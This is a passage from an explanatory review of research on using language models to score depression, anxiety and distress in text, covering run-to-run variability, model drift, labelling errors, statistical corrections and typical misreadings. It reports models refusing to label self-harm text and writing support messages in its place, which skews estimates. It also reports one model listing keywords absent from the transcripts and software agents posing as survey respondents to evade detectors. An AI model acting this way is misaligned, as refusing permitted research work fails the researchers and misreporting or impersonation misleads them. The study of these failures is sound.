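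Attempts to stop respondents from using AI have had mixed results. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among 50 people they had asked not to use it, but the drop from four cases to none could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, where they blocked copying and pasting, at least 27% of respondents still appeared to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. An unrelated question about whom respondents would like to have dinner with was more informative, as 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the 153 others.

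Software agents that complete the whole survey are harder to detect. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors readily catch simple AI use but do little better than chance when an agent imitates a particular person throughout. Combining several traces of the agents' behaviour raised the average AUC by 0.14 over the best existing detector. Such agents could make the results of a depression study look better. If the same agent writes the paragraph and fills in the PHQ-9, the two will probably agree, and the researchers would see a high correlation that doesn't reflect any person's mental state.

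## Would another model, prompt or run change the result?

The score for a given text may change when researchers rerun the model, reword the prompt or use a different model. A company can also change the model behind a product name without telling its users. If the text is transcribed from speech, the transcription software adds errors too. To separate these effects, researchers change one thing at a time.

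Repeated runs differ because a language model usually picks each token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable ones. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable token. This removes most of the variation, but Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that differences in the computing environment can still affect the output.

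### Three models, three runs and four transcripts

*Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared runs, models and transcripts for the same 111 people in Scotland. Each person recorded a minute or two of speech about daily life during a Covid lockdown and, on the same day, filled in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, which scores anxiety and depression separately from 0 to 21. Each recording had four transcripts, one by a human and three by different versions of the speech recognition program Whisper, which made 8.6 to 10.1 errors per 100 words. Three small open models each estimated both scores three times from every transcript, at a temperature of about 0.7.

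They measured consistency between runs with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every run separates people in the same way and near 0 if the differences between runs are much larger than the differences between people. Gemma 2 stayed between 0.95 and 0.96 on all the transcripts, and Phi-4 between 0.89 and 0.93. Llama 3.1 was less consistent even with human transcripts, at 0.75 for anxiety and 0.82 for depression. With the transcripts that had the most errors, it fell to 0.36 for anxiety and 0.38 for depression. The paper's abstract gives the fall as 0.82 to 0.36, which combines the higher depression figure with the lower anxiety figure. None of the transcripts had an error rate between 0 and 8.6%, so the study can't show how many errors it takes to make Llama less consistent.

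The models' scores correlated with the speakers' own scores as follows:

| | Anxiety, human transcript | Anxiety, 10% errors | Depression, human transcript | Depression, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Llama's correlations fell much less than its consistency, partly because Loweimi and colleagues averaged the three runs before comparing them with the questionnaire. If a single run has a reliability of 0.38, the average of three has a reliability of (3 × 0.38)/(1 + 2 × 0.38) = 0.65. A single Llama run would probably give weaker correlations. The researchers recommend averaging three runs. They also found that choosing a better model mattered more than choosing a better transcription program.

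On human transcripts, Phi-4's and Gemma's scores correlated with each other at 0.87 for anxiety and 0.84 for depression, far more closely than either model's scores correlated with the questionnaire. A similar score from a second model is therefore weak evidence that the first model's score is right.

The models agreed much less on their evidence. The prompt told them to list the words in the transcript that had influenced each score. Loweimi and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of different words across both. Two lists of five words with one word in common would get 1/9, or 0.11. The average overlap between models was 0.22 to 0.25 for anxiety and 0.07 to 0.17 for depression. This measure may understate agreement, because two models can quote different words from the same sentence. But even repeated runs of one model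 overlapped by only 0.21 to 0.62 for depression. Llama also listed phrases the speaker had never used, such as "social withdrawal", and only 77% to 81% of its keywords appeared in the transcript. A clinician who sees such a list beside a score shouldn't assume that it explains the score.

### Why a repeatable score can still be wrong

Averaging several runs makes a score more reliable but not necessarily valid, because it leaves any error that the model makes every time.

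The speech study probably contains an error that repeats across runs. When Phi-4 listed its evidence for anxiety, the most frequent word was "erm". Half the speakers were 62 or older, and the researchers cite earlier evidence that hesitations in older people's speech are not a sign of anxiety. A model that treats "erm" as a sign of anxiety will overrate the same hesitant speakers on every run. The prompt probably contributed to the error, because it told the models to look for hesitation markers and named "erm" as one.

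Whisper tends to leave out hesitations, and Loweimi and colleagues suggest that this is why Phi-4's anxiety scores became slightly more accurate with the worst transcripts. The evidence is thin. The largest version of Whisper also tended to drop hesitations, but with its transcripts the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.43, and differences this small could be due to chance among 111 people.

### Small changes to the prompt

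Repeating a run can't show how much the result depends on the prompt. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that ranked genes under two similar prompts. Each prompt produced nearly the same ranking on every run, but the two prompts' rankings differed.

*Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026) had four models rate the risk that each of 50 invented patients would need hospital admission. Each patient started with 15 features, such as a diagnosis, a depression rating and hours of sleep. The researchers then added up to 50 details with little or no medical relevance, such as eye colour and whether the patient liked chocolate. They used a neutral prompt and three others that stressed logic, human consequences or clinical judgement, and ran each combination five times.

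As the irrelevant details accumulated, GPT-4o mini's ratings moved further from its original ones under all four prompts. The same happened with Llama 3.3 under three prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two, while Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear effect under most of them. The paper's abstract reports a significant effect for every model and prompt, which is more than these results show. Gemini responded more to the prompt that stressed logic. Unlike the neutral prompt, that one also required the separate features' contributions to add up exactly, so it changed the task as well as the tone.

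The order of the texts can matter too. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports how chatbots rated a list of items on different days. Sending the same prompt twice on the same day showed how much the ratings varied at random. Reordering the items added to the differences for every chatbot. Researchers who put many survey answers into one prompt could have the same problem, which they can avoid by sending each answer separately.

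### Updates behind an unchanged name

Researchers who use a model over the internet depend on the provider to keep it the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider keeps the model but delivers it differently, from "product drift", in which the provider replaces or removes the model. After either change, an earlier validation no longer describes the model in use, and the old results give no sign that they are out of date.

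A model's behaviour can change a lot under the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one model name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The provider could switch that name to an updated version. To avoid this, researchers often use a dated name, which should always refer to the same version.

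Using the same dated version of a model may not be enough to reproduce a result. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024. The experiment showed a strong effect in May 2026, but in June it gave exactly zero in all eight repetitions. The researchers checked their procedure and the model name, and concluded that the provider had updated the model without announcing it. However, they had no direct evidence of an update, and a software fault could also produce eight exact zeros.

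Researchers can detect changes in a model by keeping a fixed set of human-coded texts and rescoring it at intervals. They should compare any difference with the normal variation between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument* summarises research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. With an open model, researchers can avoid unannounced updates by keeping a copy on their own computers.

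### How labelling errors change conclusions

Researchers usually label texts to answer some further question, such as whether a therapy reduced distress. A model's overall accuracy is then a poor guide, because the answer also depends on which texts the model gets wrong. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show this with a simulated drug trial in which an annotator reads 10,000 patients' notes and labels those that mention a side effect. The drug's true effect is to raise the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0.

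| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the drug, 1% without | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the drug, 30% without | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the truth. Its random errors pull the estimate towards zero, but errors that differ between the groups can push it in either direction. Such errors could occur in a therapy trial if the therapy teaches patients new ways to describe their feelings and the model misclassifies those descriptions.

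Yang and Wang then reanalysed two published studies. In a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American pupils, the programme's effect on the pupils' essays was 0.44 when humans graded them. Grades from each of eight language models also showed a benefit on the same essays, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The estimate closest to the human one came from a model whose grades had a correlation of 0.65 with the human grades, not from the model with the highest correlation (0.73). In a study of how Russian state television credits or blames officials for economic news, some models reproduced the original finding and others reversed it.

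In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They used 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including emotion, hate speech and political ideology, but no symptoms of mental illness. Eighteen models, run at a temperature of 0 with five to seven prompts per task, produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the kind a social scientist might test, about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. For each, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels on the same texts.

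| | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | GPT-4o | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 59% | 32% | 32% | 93% |
| Finds a difference in the opposite direction | 16% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 50% | 32% | 31% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it is not the share of published findings that are wrong. Baumann and colleagues also count any change in statistical significance as an error, so a p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's labels counts as a wrong conclusion. The error rate was highest near the 0.05 threshold, at close to 70%, but errors also occurred far from it. When GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction,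 the estimated size was still off by 40% on average.

High accuracy did not guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 had a 50% risk of error. Agreement among the human coders also did not predict which tasks had a low risk of error. Baumann and colleagues report that prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the variation their analysis explained, but the analysis explained only 15% of the total variation. It also compared only broad features of the prompts, such as whether they included examples, so this is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

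A dishonest researcher could exploit this variation. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction. These figures are high partly because each task had at least 90 combinations to choose from. With only the seven best models, a false finding was still possible for 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

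Larger models had a lower overall risk, but in the Llama family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered it only from 37% to 32%. All 18 models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the rates for current models may be lower. Using a human-coded sample to pick the best model for each task reduced the risk by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

Human labels helped most. Using 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model labels cut the false-positive rate to about 10%, and using 1,000 cut the overall risk to about 20%. Adding the human labels to the model's labels without a statistical correction left the false-positive rate at 30% or more. Statistical corrections brought it close to the intended 5%, but in some cases the share of real differences missed was up to 60 percentage points higher than when the labels were simply combined.

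### Correcting a percentage with 500 human-coded answers

The best-known corrections are prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Both combine a model's labels for every text with human labels for a random sample, which are used to estimate the model's errors.

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 survey answers as distressed. Researchers draw 500 of the answers at random, and people code them without seeing the model's labels:

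| | Coders: distressed | Coders: not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: distressed | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Model: not distressed | 10 | 340 | 350 |
| Total | 120 | 380 | 500 |

In this sample, the model labels 30% of answers as distressed and the coders label 24%. The model's estimate is six points too high, so the corrected figure for all 10,000 answers is 30 − 6 = 24%.

The uncertainty depends on how often the model and the coders disagree. Here they disagree on 50 of the 500 answers, or 10%. The difference between the two labels is −1 for 40 answers, +1 for 10 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The model's own labels have a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. If the 10,000 answers are a sample from a wider population, the usual formula for the standard error gives:

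√(0.0964/500 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.015, or about 1.5 points

This is slightly too high here, because the formula treats the 500 answers as separate from the 10,000. The 500 human labels alone would also give 24%, but with a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76/500) = 0.019, or 1.9 points. Researchers without a model would need to code about 850 answers to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

Without a correction, the researchers would report 30% with a standard error of about half a percentage point. Their 95% confidence interval would run from 29% to 31%, far from the coders' figure. More answers would narrow the interval without making it more accurate.

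The gain disappears if the model is poor. If it disagreed with the coders on 20% of the answers, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 2.0 points, larger than with the human labels alone. Some newer versions of the method give the model's labels less weight when those labels add little. Baumann and colleagues tested one of these versions and found that, with 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone still did better on average.

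The same idea works for comparisons between groups. In the notation of Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, researchers replace each label with a corrected value:

Ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Sᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the model's label for answer i, and Yᵢ is the human label. Sᵢ is 1 if a person coded the answer and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the answer's chance of entering the human-coded sample, which is 500/10,000 = 0.05 in the example. An answer that nobody coded keeps the model's label. If the model's label is 1 and the coder's is 0, the corrected value is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19, because each coded answer represents 20 in the full set. If the labels are reversed, it is 20. The average over all 10,000 answers is again 24%. The individual values make no sense as labels, but researchers can use them in a regression to test, for example, whether distress is more common among the unemployed. Design-based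 supervised learning improves on the model's label by first using the human-coded answers to predict the coders' labels.

Wang and Li tested whether it helps to ask the model for a probability, such as 0.7, instead of a yes or no. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on opinions in news articles, hate speech and reports of protests. Probabilities reduced the typical error by 3% to 21% with the simpler correction and by 1% to 4% with the learned correction. On the hate speech and protest data, however, uncorrected probabilities had a smaller typical error than either correction in five of six comparisons. Correction removes the model's bias, but relying on a few hundred human labels adds uncertainty that may be larger than the bias. Researchers can't tell how large the bias is without human labels.

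### What the correction assumes

The human-coded answers must be a random sample with known selection probabilities. Researchers may include more answers that are difficult for the model, as long as every answer has some chance of being selected and they record that chance. If they instead pick answers that look interesting, the formula no longer holds.

Researchers must also use the same prompt and model for all the answers and must not tune the prompt on the human-coded sample, or the correction would be too small. Fang and colleagues suggest dividing the human-coded texts into three parts: 10% to 20% for writing prompts, 40% to 60% for choosing the best one, and 20% to 30% for measuring its accuracy.

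The basic methods treat the human labels as correct. They change the model's 30% to the figure the coders would have given, which may not be the share of respondents who felt distressed. They also don't identify which of the other 9,500 answers the model got wrong.

### When the human labels are noisy too

A majority vote among coders doesn't solve this last problem if the coders tend to make the same mistakes. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second correction. Two people code a random sample, and an expert then decides the label for a random part of it. The expert's labels correct the coders' labels, which in turn correct the model's.

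Suppose an expert reviews 125 of the 500 answers in the example. The coders had labelled 24% of these as distressed, but the expert labels 28%. A simple version of the method would add this four-point difference to the earlier figure of 24%, giving 28%. The full method also uses the pattern of the coders' answers to make the estimate more precise. Researchers can send the expert more of the answers the coders disagreed on, but they must include some the coders agreed on, because both coders may be wrong.

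Chew and Williams simulated datasets of 50,000 texts to test how well the method estimates the relation between a label and another variable. When they treated the coders' majority vote as the truth, the 95% confidence intervals never contained the correct value. With the second correction, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Adding the coders' labels to the expert's reduced the typical error by 10% to 17%, except when the coders and the model were both poor.

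Estimates of a simple percentage were less affected. With the majority vote, they were nearly correct on average, but their intervals were too narrow and contained the true percentage in only 43% to 82% of the simulations. The new method fixed this too, but it still depends on the expert being right. An expert who overlooks quiet despair would bias the final result.

Coders may also disagree because they judge the same words differently, and an expert can't settle that kind of disagreement. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) therefore estimate a separate average for each group of coders. When GPT-5.2 rated how offensive comments were, its uncorrected confidence intervals contained an age group's average rating only 12% to 53% of the time, depending on the prompt. Correcting the estimates with human ratings raised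 this to 95%. The approach suits questions about how readers perceive a post, not how its writer felt.

### What a study should record

Many studies leave out details others need to repeat them. *OLAF* (2025), a paper on labelling in software research, notes that even studies reporting human-level accuracy sometimes omit the prompt, the model version or the settings. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models. Of the 85 that recommended it, 48 did not discuss checking the model's labels.

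Two checklists now cover this. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, set out 19 main items for medical research. In July 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, introduced a similar checklist, GUIDE-LLM, for the behavioural sciences. For a study that infers mental states from text, the record should include at least:

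- the exact model version, and whether the researchers ran it themselves or used a provider's service
- the full prompt, including the codebook, any examples, and the number and order of texts in each request
- the temperature and other settings, the number of runs, and how the researchers combined them
- the date of every request, since the provider may have changed the model between them
- for speech, the transcription software and its error rate on a sample of the recordings
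- the human labels, how the researchers chose the texts for coding, and each text's chance of selection
- every combination of model, prompt and settings that they tried, with the result of each

Discarded attempts are the easiest to leave out of a report because they don't appear in the final analysis. Fang and colleagues recommend software that automatically logs every request and response. Baumann and colleagues advise registering the models and prompts before the analysis and reporting results from all of them. If a study used three models and four prompts, readers could then see whether all 12 combinations support its conclusion or only the one in the abstract. A conclusion that holds in only two or three combinations needs more human-coded data.

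## What do models misread in text about distress?

Checking a model against a random sample of human labels shows how often it is wrong, but researchers also have to sort the errors by type to find out why. Some models label ordinary sadness as illness, while others miss distress that the writer only hints at or plays down. Fixing one problem can make the other worse.

### Ordinary sadness

Suppose somebody posts, "I've been heartbroken since our dog died on Sunday." Under a codebook that reserves "moderate" for distress that disrupts daily life, this is "mild". A model might still choose "moderate" because "heartbroken" is a strong word, or because it assumes the writer can't sleep or work. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) found both patterns in the explanations that two open models gave for their labels, although such explanations may not reflect how a model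 reached its answer.

The researchers used 1,198 posts from six Reddit forums for groups such as fathers and veterans. None of the forums is mainly about mental health. At least four members of the group and four outsiders rated each post's distress as none, mild, or moderate and above. Only the group members knew which forum a post came from, and their combined rating was the reference standard:

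| | Rated too high | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' combined rating | 18% | 19% |
| Olmo 3 | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral 3 | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% |

The outsiders' errors were balanced, so a lack of inside knowledge doesn't explain why the open models rated distress too high. When group members saw mild distress at most, the open models gave the right label only 31% to 44% of the time. GPT-5's errors balanced overall, but it also tended to overrate posts with little distress, and it underrated 39% of those with the most. Random error alone would produce some of this pattern, because a post labelled "none" can only be rated too high and one in the top category only too low. The commercial models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may err differently.

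Most of the posts had passed through a keyword search and a language model that picked out emotional content, which made overrating modestly more likely. One version of Olmo 3 overrated 41% of all posts, compared with 36% of those drawn at random. Telling the open models which community a post came from reduced overrating but increased underrating. On the men's forum, overrating fell from 27% to 24% and underrating rose from 12% to 18%, so the total error grew.

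How much a model overestimates distress also depends on its instructions. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 "raters", and applied them all to 189 interviews. On average, 35% of the raters that ranked people reasonably well (an AUC of at least 0.70) flagged a given person who had reported few or no symptoms on the PHQ-8. Telling models to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent lowered the share of people flagged by a median of 27 percentage points.

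AUC measures how well a model ranks people, so it doesn't show whether the model flags too many or too few of them. In Lin's study, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC in typical configurations, but Qwen would flag 24 people in 100 and Mistral would flag 80. Of the 30 in that 100 who screened positive on the questionnaire, Qwen would miss 14 and Mistral would miss one. Resetting each rater's threshold with 40 labelled participants raised average accuracy from 61% to 75%.

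Both prompted models and models trained on human labels can over-label emotions. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, eight of nine prompted models applied more emotion labels to Reddit posts than the human coders did (their sensitivity was higher than their positive predictive value). BERT and BART, which researchers had trained on the same coders' labels, also applied too many. A version of Mistral adapted for psychological conversation over-labelled the most, with 44% of its labels wrong, compared with 34% for ordinary Mistral.

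A model can have high overall accuracy and still make these errors. A better check is to collect texts about bereavement, exams or break-ups that people rated as low in distress, and count how often the model overestimates the distress.

### Ambiguous events after a disclosure

A remark about low mood can also change how a model interprets the events around it. Fong, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) with 604 short invented accounts of ambiguous encounters. One might describe a colleague who smiles at the narrator but keeps typing. They presented each account alone, after a few sentences disclosing low mood, and after a disclosure of social anxiety. The low-mood version combined three PHQ-9 symptoms, including either low mood or loss of interest.

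Eight open models first listed possible explanations for the other person's behaviour. The simulated user then asked about the event three more times without adding any facts. Another model rated the answers, and its labels agreed well with those of two psychologists on a sample (kappa 0.82). The first answers contained the following shares of each kind of explanation:

| | No disclosure | Low mood | Social anxiety |
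|---|---|---|---|
| Negative explanation | 30.5% | 38.9% | 33.6% |
| Positive explanation | 17.6% | 16.9% | 18.4% |
| Other person thinks badly of the user | 9.7% | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| Other person thinks well of the user | 18.2% | 20.7% | 21.3% |

After the low-mood disclosure, every model gave negative explanations more often, with the largest rise in Qwen3-8B (from 22.7% to 39.2%). But the explanations also described the other person as seeing the user slightly more kindly. This may be because "negative" was defined broadly, to include any distress or adverse circumstance. An explanation such as "she could see you were struggling and gave you space" could count as negative and still show goodwill towards the user.

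As the user kept asking, the models became more reassuring and more certain. Fong and colleagues measured both changes with a single index, which gives more weight to confident statements and is positive when favourable views of the user outweigh unfavourable ones. The index rose from 4.9% in the first answer to 20.0% in the last when the user had disclosed low mood, and from 3.8% to 17.7% when the user had not.

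The models in this experiment were explaining another person's behaviour, not rating the user's depression. A similar effect could still distort the scoring of long survey answers if an early sentence about low mood leads a model to count later, neutral remarks as symptoms. Researchers can test for this by scoring the later remarks with and without the early sentence.

### Hints and played-down symptoms

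"I've found a new home for the cat, and things will be simpler for everyone soon" could be a sign of suicidal intent, even though it mentions neither death nor low mood. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) calls suicidal thoughts explicit when the writer states them directly, and implicit when they come through metaphor, sarcasm or distorted thinking. A model that compares a text with the wording of a label will find few matches when the thoughts are implicit.

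*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that models could handle explicit statements but had difficulty with implied ones. Concrete events are much easier for models to identify. In *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025), they found more than 96% of cases when the text plainly described an observable event, such as someone accidentally pulling a gun's trigger. Many of the essays from which GPT-4 failed to infer suicidal thoughts contained no hint of them, and a human reader does no better with such texts.

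Models may also notice a symptom and then discount it. For example, a model might discount the nightmares when someone says, "I still have nightmares about the crash, but I haven't missed a day's work and my sister's been wonderful." In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) gave five models interviews in which 555 people described stressful experiences without being asked directly about symptoms. A separate structured clinical interview established each person's diagnoses.

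Zhu and colleagues counted keywords in the explanations that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote for its decisions. For anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), symptom words appeared more often in explanations for the cases it missed than for those it found. In the missed anxiety cases, words about coping, support and normal functioning were also more common. Zhu and colleagues infer that the model played down symptoms when the text showed signs of resilience. But some of the symptom words may come from explanations that noted the absence of symptoms, such as "no nightmares or flashbacks".

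Accuracy is a poor measure here too. GPT-4.1 Mini was the most accurate of the five models on depression, at 86%, but always answering "no" would have scored 85%, because only 81 of the 555 people had depression. On anxiety, its 72% was slightly worse than always answering "no" (73%). Researchers should instead report sensitivity, separately for explicit and implied cases. They can also delete the sentence about coping from a text and see whether the model's label changes.

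### Negation, jokes and song lyrics

Tools that count words misread both "I'm not suicidal, just worn out", which denies the alarming word it contains, and "It's not as if anyone would miss me", which is more worrying but contains no alarming word. Language models take the "not" into account, but may still make mistakes when a sentence has several negatives or when "not" is far from the symptom. *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024), a survey, says that irony and exaggeration often cause errors in sentiment analysis, where negation also matters greatly. Published error rates for current models on denied symptoms are scarce, but researchers can measure them by testing models on pairs of sentences that differ only in the negation.

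The words in ironic writing are a poor guide to what the writer means. "Kill me now, the printer's jammed again" is a complaint about a printer, but some people joke about suicide because they are thinking of it. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) attributes models' trouble with sarcasm to missing context and the lack of vocal tone, among other causes.

*FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,049 memes from a Reddit forum for jokes about suicide, 903 of which used irony, metaphor or a pun. Models tended to underrate the more severe memes, especially the figurative ones. Microsoft's content filter, Azure AI Content Safety, also gave figurative memes lower self-harm scores than literal ones of the same severity. But it wrongly flagged 30% of the memes that coders had placed in the lowest category, which covered memes with no suicidal thoughts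 or behaviour.

People also find such material hard to interpret. Agreement between the coders (kappa) was 0.65 for severity and 0.56 for figurative language. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) dropped 14 items because none of the annotators understood the references to games and comics. Even when a meme is labeled correctly, the person who posted it may have been joking.

A line from a sad song may express the poster's mood or just their liking for the band. If the poster leaves out the title and quotation marks, a model may treat the words as the poster's own. A codebook can exclude lyrics, as the WPG-MoE guideline does, but the rule works only if the model recognizes lyrics. Researchers can check this by adding known lyrics to the test set, some with the song's title and some without.

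### Another person, or another year

"My sister hasn't got out of bed for a week, and I don't know how to help her" describes a serious symptom in the writer's sister. A model can identify the symptom correctly but attribute it to the wrong person, as with the carers' posts in the Weibo audit. Aquilina and colleagues' codebook therefore rates distress about somebody else as "none". That rule may miss the writer's own distress, because people who care for a depressed relative may be struggling themselves.

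Models can also mistake past distress for current distress. The PHQ-9 covers the last two weeks, so "I couldn't get out of bed in 2015" should add nothing to the score. Two psychiatrists reviewed cases in which Moon and colleagues' model disagreed with the speaker's own PHQ-9 score. They commented that the model overemphasized past events and that its key words should take account of time. Yet they called the model's judgement appropriate in several of these cases, sometimes because the speaker had described a hard childhood, which makes depression more likely but isn't a current symptom.

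One remedy is to have the model record who has each symptom, and when, before it gives a score. Researchers can then replace "my sister" with "I", or "in 2015" with "this week", in the text and check that the score changes.

### Local idioms and physical illness

Every culture has its own stock phrases for suffering, which anthropologists call idioms of distress. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe, for example, talk of *kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much". A model that takes the phrase literally might record poor concentration, or nothing at all. Such misreadings can also occur within one language. When outsiders in a study by Aquilina and colleagues saw distress in randomly chosen posts from a veterans' forum, they thought 86% of those posts were asking for support, while veterans thought 63% were. The researchers link this to military norms of self-reliance, although the difference narrowly missed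 statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Before using a model in a new setting, researchers can ask local speakers to list such expressions and write test sentences that use them.

People with a physical illness can describe their symptoms in the same words as people with depression. A cancer patient might write, "Since the chemo started, I sleep badly, can't eat and have no energy." That covers three PHQ-9 items without any mention of low mood. The questionnaire has the same weakness, because the patient would truthfully tick all three. Two speakers in Moon and colleagues' review had PHQ-9 scores of 5 and 6, but the model predicted 0 for both. The psychiatrists agreed with the predictions and noted that symptoms unrelated to mood had probably raised the questionnaire scores. A standard accuracy test would count such predictions as errors.

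Other psychological conditions overlap with depression too. In Lin's study, people below the depression threshold were more likely to be flagged if they had more PTSD symptoms, even after allowing for their PHQ-8 scores. People who talked more were also flagged more often. Separate subtotals for mood and bodily symptoms would help expose this problem, as would a test on physically ill people whom a clinician has found not to be depressed.

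### Quotations that don't support the score

Some systems attach a quotation to each score so a person can check it. If the model has made up the words, as Llama did with some of its keywords in the Scottish speech study, a text search will catch it. A real quotation that doesn't justify the score is harder to spot. For example, a model might rate sleep problems as "nearly every day" and quote "I was up late on Friday". In Li and colleagues' life-history interviews, the passages behind false alarms covered more loosely related topics than those behind correct detections.

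A reviewer who sees the model's score first may read it into the quotation, so it is safer to show a second person only the quotations and ask what score the quotations support. Researchers can also delete the quoted passage and run the model again. If the score stays the same, the model was probably relying on something else in the text.

### Refusals and safety filters

Developers train models to be careful with talk of self-harm, so a model asked to label such text may instead decline to answer or write a message encouraging the person to seek help. Software built to read a label then records nothing.

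Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had Llama 3.3 70B classify 200 requests to chatbots, on subjects from chemistry to self-harm. For eight of them (4%), it refused or wrote a support message instead of giving a usable label. All eight were among the 22 self-harm requests that the dataset marked as harmful, so the model failed on 36% of that group. It labelled all 19 self-harm requests that only sounded dangerous.

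The same pattern in a survey would bias the results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers describe suicidal thoughts, and the model refuses to label 18 of those 50 but labels everything else correctly. Less than 2% of all the answers would be unlabelled, but these would be more than a third of the answers that describe suicidal thoughts. If a researcher dropped the unlabelled answers, the estimated rate would fall from 5% to 3.3% (32 of 982). Counting them as "no" would lower it to 3.2%.

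Recent models seem to refuse less often, although published rates for commercial models labelling self-harm text are scarce. The closest evidence is from *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026), which tested how eight models replied to the writers of posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Across three datasets, Phi-4-mini refused outright or only deflected in 21% to 28% of its replies, compared with 10% to 19% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3% to 7% for GPT-4o mini. Rates for the other five models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5 9B, were mostly near zero. A model may refuse at a different rate when labelling a text than when replying to a person in distress.

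A model may also give a label that is too mild, as Fodor and colleagues suspected GPT-4.1 of doing. This is harder to find than a refusal because no label is missing. To find such errors, researchers have to compare the model's labels with human ones at each level of severity.

Some services also run a separate safety filter, which may block a text before it reaches the model. Chen and colleagues' tests on memes suggest that if a service blocked everything its filter flagged, it would generally remove a larger share of severe texts than of less severe ones. Azure's filter flagged 27% of memes expressing a wish to be dead and 66% of those about suicide attempts. The figures were 24% and 58% for OpenAI's filter, and 31% and 43% for Meta's Llama Guard.

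Researchers need to count refusals separately for each model. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a paper on nationality bias, a search for typical refusal phrases flagged 67 responses in one dataset. A manual check confirmed that 63 were refusals, all from Llama 3.1. The other four were real answers with a refusal phrase in the middle, so searching only the start of each response would have avoided those errors.

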